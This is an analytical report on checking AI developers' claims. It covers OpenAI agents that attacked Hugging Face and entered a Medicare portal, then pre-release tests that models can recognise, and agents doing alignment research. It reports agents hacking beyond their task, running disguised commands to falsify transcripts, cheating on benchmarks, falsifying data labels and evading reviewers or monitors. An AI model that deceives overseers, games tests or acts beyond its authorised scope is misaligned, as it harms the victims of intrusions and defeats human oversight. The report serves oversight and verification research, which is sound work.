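| Source of the evidence | Partly its own logs | OpenAI, with some facts from Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Check against Hugging Face's records | These are the records | Credentials, a server name and a storage account | Hugging Face's published timeline |
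| Control over publication | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The three researchers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

The transcripts record what each agent did, including its written reasoning. The messages come from a message board that the agents improvised on an OpenAI server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

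OpenAI's report does not count the agents, so these figures rest on one analysis of data that OpenAI supplied. Hugging Face could hardly have produced them, because a log of incoming commands does not normally show how many separate agents sent them. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) refers to "the agent" in the singular.

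Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, and they checked carefully whether their data was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple text search, including some they already had. With this fuller set, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. Without the test, they would have unknowingly based their findings on a minority of the evidence.

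But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Checking one against the other is like comparing a company's sales ledger with its dispatch notes. It catches careless omissions, and faking both sets of records consistently would take some effort, but no outsider has confirmed either set. The agents might also have altered the messages. By 19 July some of them had administrator rights over the message server, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. Wijk and colleagues thought material changes by agents were unlikely but could not rule them out.

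Hugging Face's log could fill this gap. An investigator could draw 300 of the 17,600 actions at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. If 1% of the actions were missing from the transcripts, the chance of finding all 300 would be about 5% (0.99 to the power 300), so finding them all would be good evidence that less than 1% were missing. The investigator could also look for commands from the transcripts in Hugging Face's log. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 actions to test the method. Hugging Face's log would probably have times for thousands.

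They did compare one date with Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day.

### The conditions on the outside report

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. This scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, which began in May, and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded whether the agents had broken into other organisations for unrelated reasons and whether OpenAI had responded well. Fortune (2026) pointed out the date limit when it compared the two reports.

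OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. The researchers kept the right to say whether anything important had been removed, and they wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

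The researchers acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A financial auditor who hopes to keep a client faces similar pressure. The redactions are probably a smaller weakness than whatever OpenAI did not hand over, because readers know roughly where the redactions are but nobody outside OpenAI can see what else is missing.

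The choice of analyst also matters. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis, including the classification behind the figure of 700. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The researchers found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. It did sometimes adopt the attackers' point of view. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

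Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident. It first tried to analyze its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from another developer, on its own computers.

### Where the accounts disagree

The largest disagreement is about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as cheating by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce the required answer for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way, so they tried to find out how to fool it.

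This last account is the most convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company, but it is not certain. OpenAI had the same material and more, and the researchers did not see its report before publication, so neither side has had to explain the difference. Some of the 700 agents may have been looking for answers and others for information about the scorer.

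Hugging Face's reading was reasonable given what it could see, because an agent that takes private test data appears to be stealing answers, whatever it wants the data for. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts, which record reasoning that Hugging Face's log could not contain, contradict Fortune's suggestion that the AI did not even know it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating research. They also found that between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

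According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The evidence for such an investigation has to come from the developer, and a model's written reasoning is still a statement by the audited entity. The reasoning in this case is fairly credible because much of it consists of open plans to cheat, which no agent would write to make itself look good.

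The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified their transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the examples were small, obvious experiments, and the researchers cannot exclude subtler ones. The two statements might refer to different logs, but the researchers guess that a real check on cheating would have used transcripts like theirs, so OpenAI's reassurance looks too strong.

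An altered agent transcript is like the false monthly bank statements that Satyam's chairman supplied. The remedy in both cases is to check the other party's records. If an agent falsifies its transcript, the victim's log still holds the command that arrived.

The accounts also differ on a smaller point, the number of working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues say two, and OpenAI says 14. Perhaps the agent reported two before it had checked the rest. The victim's records are most useful for checking details like this. Hugging Face issued the credentials, so it could presumably settle from its own records which ones the agents used and when.

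### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and in September told the Australian government, which had not noticed.

If somebody had asked the portal's operator in July whether an AI agent had got into its files, the operator would have honestly answered that it knew of nothing. It would have been an uninformed confirmer, even though its own access log may have contained the evidence in a few lines that looked like an ordinary visit. Hugging Face noticed its attackers because there were hundreds of them and its automated monitoring flagged the pattern, but one agent that opens a few files is much harder to spot.

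The absence of complaints from outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a developer's agents have behaved, just as silence after a negative request is weak evidence that the recipient agrees. Suppose a website's owner has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a quiet intrusion. Silence is then 90% likely if an intrusion took place and certain if it did not, so it lowers the odds of an intrusion by only a tenth.

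OpenAI's admission is credible for the same reason as its admission about Hugging Face, but it is not evidence that there were no other cases. The METR and Redwood investigation could not have ruled them out, since it concentrated on a week in July and did not cover break-ins unrelated to Hugging Face.

When a developer reports an intrusion to a system's owner, the owner can check the stated time and files against its own access log, if it still has one. Many organisations delete these logs after a set period, and at least two months passed between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's notice. If a developer waits a few weeks after discovering an intrusion, the only independent evidence of it could be deleted. Prompt notice, with exact times and network addresses, would be a small burden on the developer.

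Notices only help with intrusions that the developer has found and chosen to report. Somebody outside the developer has to look for the others. A developer could publish the network addresses its test machines use, so that any website owner could search for them. This would catch agents that connect directly, but miss those that go through somebody else's machine, as some of the agents at Hugging Face did.

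### How the other side's records could mislead

A victim's log is normally better evidence than a bank letter in one respect, because nobody wrote it for the auditor. But the audited entity has usually never had access to the bank's computers. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and anyone with that access may be able to delete or change records. The 17,600 actions are also only those that Hugging Face could recover. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that the count covers 9 to 13 July and that Hugging Face used its own logs among other sources.

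The agents also chose some of what went into the victim's records. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity. Its system would also have correctly recorded that somebody submitted the malicious code change, but with a false, harmless description of its purpose.

Misattribution is a larger danger, because a log records an account or a machine and not the person or model behind it. The agents at Hugging Face acted partly through other people's accounts, so a hasty reader of the log might have blamed the account holders. Hugging Face found an OpenAI server's name during its investigation, but on 16 July the company still could not say which model was responsible. A name in a log can also mislead, because an attacker who had taken over one developer's machine could use it to make that developer look guilty. The two companies could be confident of the attribution only after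 comparing details that each had found separately.

Outside confirmation can also be accurate but cover the wrong system. The agents had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Nobody disputes this, but it covers Modal's platform, not the customer's application. Modal's answer also reached the public through OpenAI's report, where OpenAI could choose which part to quote.

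Shared commercial interests are harder to judge. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and it announced in the heading of its 21 July statement that the two companies were partnering to address the incident. Hugging Face has its own reasons to understate how much its users lost, and perhaps to exaggerate the sophistication of an attacker that got so far. There is no sign that either interest distorted the facts. OpenAI's report describes more damage than Hugging Face first announced, including the agents' download of four private code repositories, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a cover-up.

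OpenAI (2026) also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks. This could have been the most useful comparison, but OpenAI's later report does not specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or against whose logs. The report describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

Hugging Face wrote its statement of 16 July before it knew whose agents had attacked it, so it could not have shaped the text to please OpenAI. The statement placed the attack on a weekend and described a swarm of automated agents, both of which agree with OpenAI's later report. Hugging Face's later technical timeline is less independent. Its summary names the test the agents were taking and explains that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure without involving the test's maintainers. Hugging Face could not have learned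 that from its own logs, so on those points it was probably repeating what OpenAI or the maintainers had told it. An investigator who wants to check a developer's account against the victim's evidence should therefore get a copy of the victim's logs before the two companies start sharing information.

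## Outside tests of AI models before release

Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of the July intrusion because OpenAI's agents had left traces on its machines. Before a model's release there are usually no such traces, so an outsider who wants independent evidence has to produce it by testing the model. The tester sets tasks, records what the model does and reports a score or a judgement. Unlike a bank's ledger, however, a product may behave differently while somebody is testing it. The best-documented example of this comes from the car industry.

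### Volkswagen's two sets of measurements

In the United States, a carmaker tests its new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. It sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen's diesels passed, meeting the limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

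The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW X5 generally stayed at or below the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen figures. California's Air Resources Board also tested the Volkswagens on its rolling road, where they met the limit.

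Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much nitrogen oxide. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in the cars detected the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

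Each laboratory result accurately measured a car in a laboratory, so the case belongs under "wrong object" among the five ways a confirmation fails. More laboratory tests would have produced more passes. The engineers found the difference because they measured the same models in a second way, and they didn't need Volkswagen's help because anyone could rent or buy a Jetta. Even so, cars with the software had been on sale in America since the 2009 model year.

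Outsiders cannot buy an AI model before its release. A model can also learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test.

### What the developer supplies

METR (2026) lists what it received from OpenAI for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and answers to a risk questionnaire.

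The outsiders who tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September depended on OpenAI in much the same way. OpenAI published their results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with the older GPT-5.5. Readers also mostly have to trust the developer that the tested version matches the released one, though cryptographic proof might change that.

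A pre-release evaluation therefore resembles a confirmation request that the company has largely filled in, because the developer decides which model the tester sees, through what connection, with which settings and for how long. The tester works out the score itself, as a bank does when it answers a blank request, but the bank has its own records and the tester depends on the developer for access. The tester's position is closer to that of an auditor who counts the stock in a warehouse the company chose, on a day the company knew about, and whose count can be accurate but still give a false picture of the business.

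The developer may also control publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that their review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had attached a similar note to its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

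The effect of a developer's right to block a bad report depends on how many testers it approached. Suppose an outside test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if a model is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. One reassuring result then triples the odds that the model is safe. If the developer approached only one tester and could not influence its findings, that result is equally strong evidence even if the developer could have blocked a bad report.

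But suppose the developer quietly asks three testers, whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable report. It will have a favourable report to publish 99.9% of the time if the model is safe and 66% if it is not, so the report raises the odds that the model is safe by only about half. If readers know the developer asked three testers and all three reported favourably, the odds rise 27-fold. A developer could therefore make its outside reports much more informative with little effort by naming every tester it asked, including those whose results it will not release.

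### Models that notice the test

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The same paper describes training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that a model misbehaved less when it believed it was being tested, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

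Newer models show awareness of being evaluated more often. According to OpenAI, in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The percentages depend on the scenarios, so they can't be compared with the 2025 figures, but the two models can be fairly compared with each other.

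Apollo also gave the models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human in follow-up questioning. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given the high rate of awareness and the short testing period.

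Recognition that Astra mentioned in its reasoning cannot explain the drop from 36% to 0.17%. Even if half of its runs on this task involved recognition and all 17 false labels came from the other half, the rate in that half would be only 0.34%. Recognition that Astra did not mention remains a possible explanation, and nobody can count it by reading the reasoning. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so searching the reasoning for such evidence may also be getting less reliable.

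OpenAI's closest equivalent to a road test is what it calls a deployment simulation. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point in the task, and used another model to imitate the responses of the staff's computer systems. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the realism, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

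The simulation is probably better evidence than a staged test because the tasks were real. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI supplied the tasks, the simulator, the monitor and the judge of realism, so outside the company, only readers of the card could have noticed an error they shared.

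### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different values from the same runs, because the model cheated often and the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
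|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some cases, Sol gained access to a task's hidden tests or expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

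METR did not consider any of the three treatments a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a ten-hour task may have been able to solve it but found a quicker way. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for skill at breaking tests. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper limit of the interval rose to more than a year of continuous work.

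METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the corresponding Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but when its own measurement failed, METR relied partly on evidence that OpenAI itself had produced. A financial auditor who gets no usable reply from a bank is in the same position, and the American rule does not let that auditor rely on the company's records alone.

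Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has reported this behaviour. In a post listed in July 2026, it reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A tester's settings can change the result even when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (software that passes information between the model and the test). According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other.

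ARC Prize compares models on a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for managing long conversations. For Astra, this system keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

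The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness. The 99.9% score on the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score.

Both scores are accurate. The higher one is roughly what customers using OpenAI's own software would get, and the lower one is the fair basis for comparing Astra with its rivals. Quoting a score without saying how it was measured can mislead readers. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9%, measured with OpenAI's software, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, measured with the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness,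 Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol.

OpenAI had already shown in July how much these settings matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. A developer that wants a good score on a test of ability has every reason to find the best settings. On a test of dangerous ability, it may prefer a low score, because that means fewer restrictions on the product. The outside tester then has to look for the settings that bring out the most ability, which takes time and computing power. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability.

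ARC Prize published the scores and costs for six reasoning settings on both harnesses, which is good practice. If it had published only one score, readers could not have known that the other harness gave a very different result. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it cannot examine part of what produced the higher score.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI based a test for Astra on a pattern from real incidents, in which agents attack public software projects to get through a difficult exercise. These are supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The test put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models generated all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

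According to OpenAI's card, Astra wrote malicious code for projects outside the exercise, created false identities and built trust with genuine contributions before submitting the malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

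On 28 September AISI published its own post, reporting that Astra carries out such activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's protective cyber filters switched off. The 29.2% is more than twice the rate in the card. AISI had presumably changed the scenarios or the way it counted, so the two Astra figures are not directly comparable.

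OpenAI writes in the card that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a test that placed a forbidden target beside a very hard exercise. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. On AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Astra may be more careful than Sol in the situations OpenAI thought of but less careful in the one AISI thought of. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on its test is limited evidence about other tasks.

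Evaluation awareness is also a weakness in AISI's result. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. However, AISI notes that other developers' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their scope, so a model's belief that nothing is real is not much protection. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

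AISI could avoid the ambiguity by using real systems, but that can put outsiders at risk. In another cyber test that summer, it gave agents live internet access so that they would work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. Some of them took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. An outside tester can drive a car on a public road at little risk to anyone, but a realistic test of agents that can attack computers can do the harm it was designed to detect. Testers will therefore probably keep using simulations and have to accept the ambiguity.

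### Which claims an outsider tested

A system card includes both the developer's own findings and those of outside testers, often in neighbouring paragraphs. The table separates the two for some of the main claims in the GPT-6 Astra card.

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | OpenAI's own evidence | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | A new set of tests, some built after training ended | Apollo: far fewer false labels, but weak evidence. AISI: more supply-chain attacks |
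| About half as many serious flags in coding work | Simulation on its staff's past tasks | No outside test |
| Harder to hijack with hidden instructions | Automated attacks | Gray Swan, a security firm: 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol |
| Critical cyber ability | Benchmarks and expert-supervised attacks on real software | Irregular, a security firm: solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol |
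| High but not Critical biological ability | Eight current tests | SecureBio, a non-profit: its highest score yet on a virology test |
| AI self-improvement below the High threshold | Five tests | No outside capability test |

Outsiders contributed most where they could score results in ways that did not depend on the model's intentions, such as whether an attack succeeded or an answer about virology was correct. Claims about alignment have less support. The alignment claim that OpenAI uses to predict the model's behaviour inside the company has no outside support, although an outsider with access to the same 54,218 tasks could have repeated the flagging with a different monitor.

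The cyber row is unusual because OpenAI claims more dangerous ability than the outside tester, Irregular, found. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The two may have used different targets and time limits, and one successful attack is enough to show that an ability exists, so Irregular's results do not refute OpenAI's claim.

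Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes cards with a similar split. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the models remain well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. It also reports the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for resisting hidden instructions. But it presents the conclusion that alignment risk is low as its own overall assessment. The card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, has a section on external testing, but readers learn little from that heading until they match each outside test to a particular claim.

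Reviewers can do that matching without any access to the model. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the Fable and Mythos card and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its aim as assessing how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not evaluating the models. Such a review is a useful check on what a developer has disclosed, but it can't establish how an undisclosed test went or whether a reported number is right.

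### Results that go against the developer's interest

Some of the most believable evidence about AI models is unfavourable evidence from their own developers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

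No outsider has confirmed those tests, and the company produced the report itself. Readers can still give it a good deal of weight, because a developer has little reason to invent a failure that delays a product. Citadelle likewise had no reason to lie in 2016 when it denied holding any of Wirecard's money.

OpenAI has now evidently shelved a release because the model failed its tests, which was a setback for the company. Passing those tests is therefore stronger evidence than it would otherwise be, but still not strong evidence. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed OpenAI's test with the forbidden target and then went out of bounds in AISI's simulation.

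A developer's interest is not always obvious. By late September OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its agents had entered other organisations' systems, and it had something to gain from appearing cautious. A Critical cyber rating brings burdensome restrictions, but it also shows customers that the model is very capable. An admission is strongest as evidence when it clearly harms the developer and has little value as publicity. OpenAI's admission about the Medicare portal meets those conditions better than its cyber rating does.

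In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded from its own observations and incidents shared by OpenAI that the model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch severe misalignment, because it suggested that worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would also have been detected. It credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing the incidents, and not training the model to hide its reasoning.

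The disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI looks for misbehaviour and reports at least some of it. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has worse tendencies, because open cheating is the easiest kind to find and a model that was good at concealment would leave fewer incidents to share. The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

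If the next system card lists fewer incidents, the model may have improved or its problems may be better hidden. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

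## Alignment research done by AI: who can check the result

In 2026 Anthropic published several studies in which AI agents did alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March) described an agent that trains safety faults out of language models with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April) announced agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The fuller write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), reports that these agents outperformed human researchers.

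In a study like this, a model designs the experiment, runs it and writes it up, and another copy of the same model may approve the work. The developer's staff are not independent of the company, and in practice they are not independent of the model either, because they rely on it to read what they don't have time to read. An outsider needs a way to find the answer without relying on the developer or its model.

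### Ten faults and a team of agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train ten faults out of small, openly available models. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Test the agents never saw |
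|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Questions with false premises, from another dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
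| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | New situations that reward deception |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal data wrongly | European data-protection cases from the same benchmark |
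| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate scoring program. The agents shared a leaderboard and could extend one another's code. The system froze each description before the agent saw a score, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards.

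The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

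In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the test the agents never saw. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

These are good results, and the unseen tests make it unlikely that the agents merely learned the benchmarks, but a different kind of test was less favourable. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward conversations and another grades the worst behaviour in each, from 1 (safe) to 10. The winning method for deception had closed most of the gap on its benchmarks, but it lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to 1. The winner for prompt injection did much better, lowering the score from 8.7 to 2.1. For both faults, a method from the middle of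 the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the benchmark gains beyond that point made almost no difference that Petri could detect.

### Who judged the work

Most of the checking in this study fell to Claude models.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the benchmarks and inspecting samples from them | Human researchers |
| Surveying the literature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
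| Designing, running and describing the methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Scoring the benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, an AI judge for others |
| Checking general ability | Fixed rules |
| Conducting and grading the Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

On the blog, Chen and colleagues argue that this research is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The paper refers more modestly to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because some of the scores come from AI judges. The judges were at least independent of the text they graded, since the small models came from other developers and the rules barred the agents from training them on Claude's answers.

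Fixed rules can also miss a problem. The scoring program disqualified a method if it damaged the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic's summary therefore states that Claude found fixes without degrading capabilities. But an appendix to the paper shows that instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of the drops triggered the rule, because with 200 test prompts it could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because the tests shared their prompts. The rule missed this pattern because it tested each method separately.

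A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write out such plans in its reasoning. It says this may not hold for future models. A copy of Opus 4.8 also confirmed the cases, so it might overlook whatever the agents overlooked.

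### The 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

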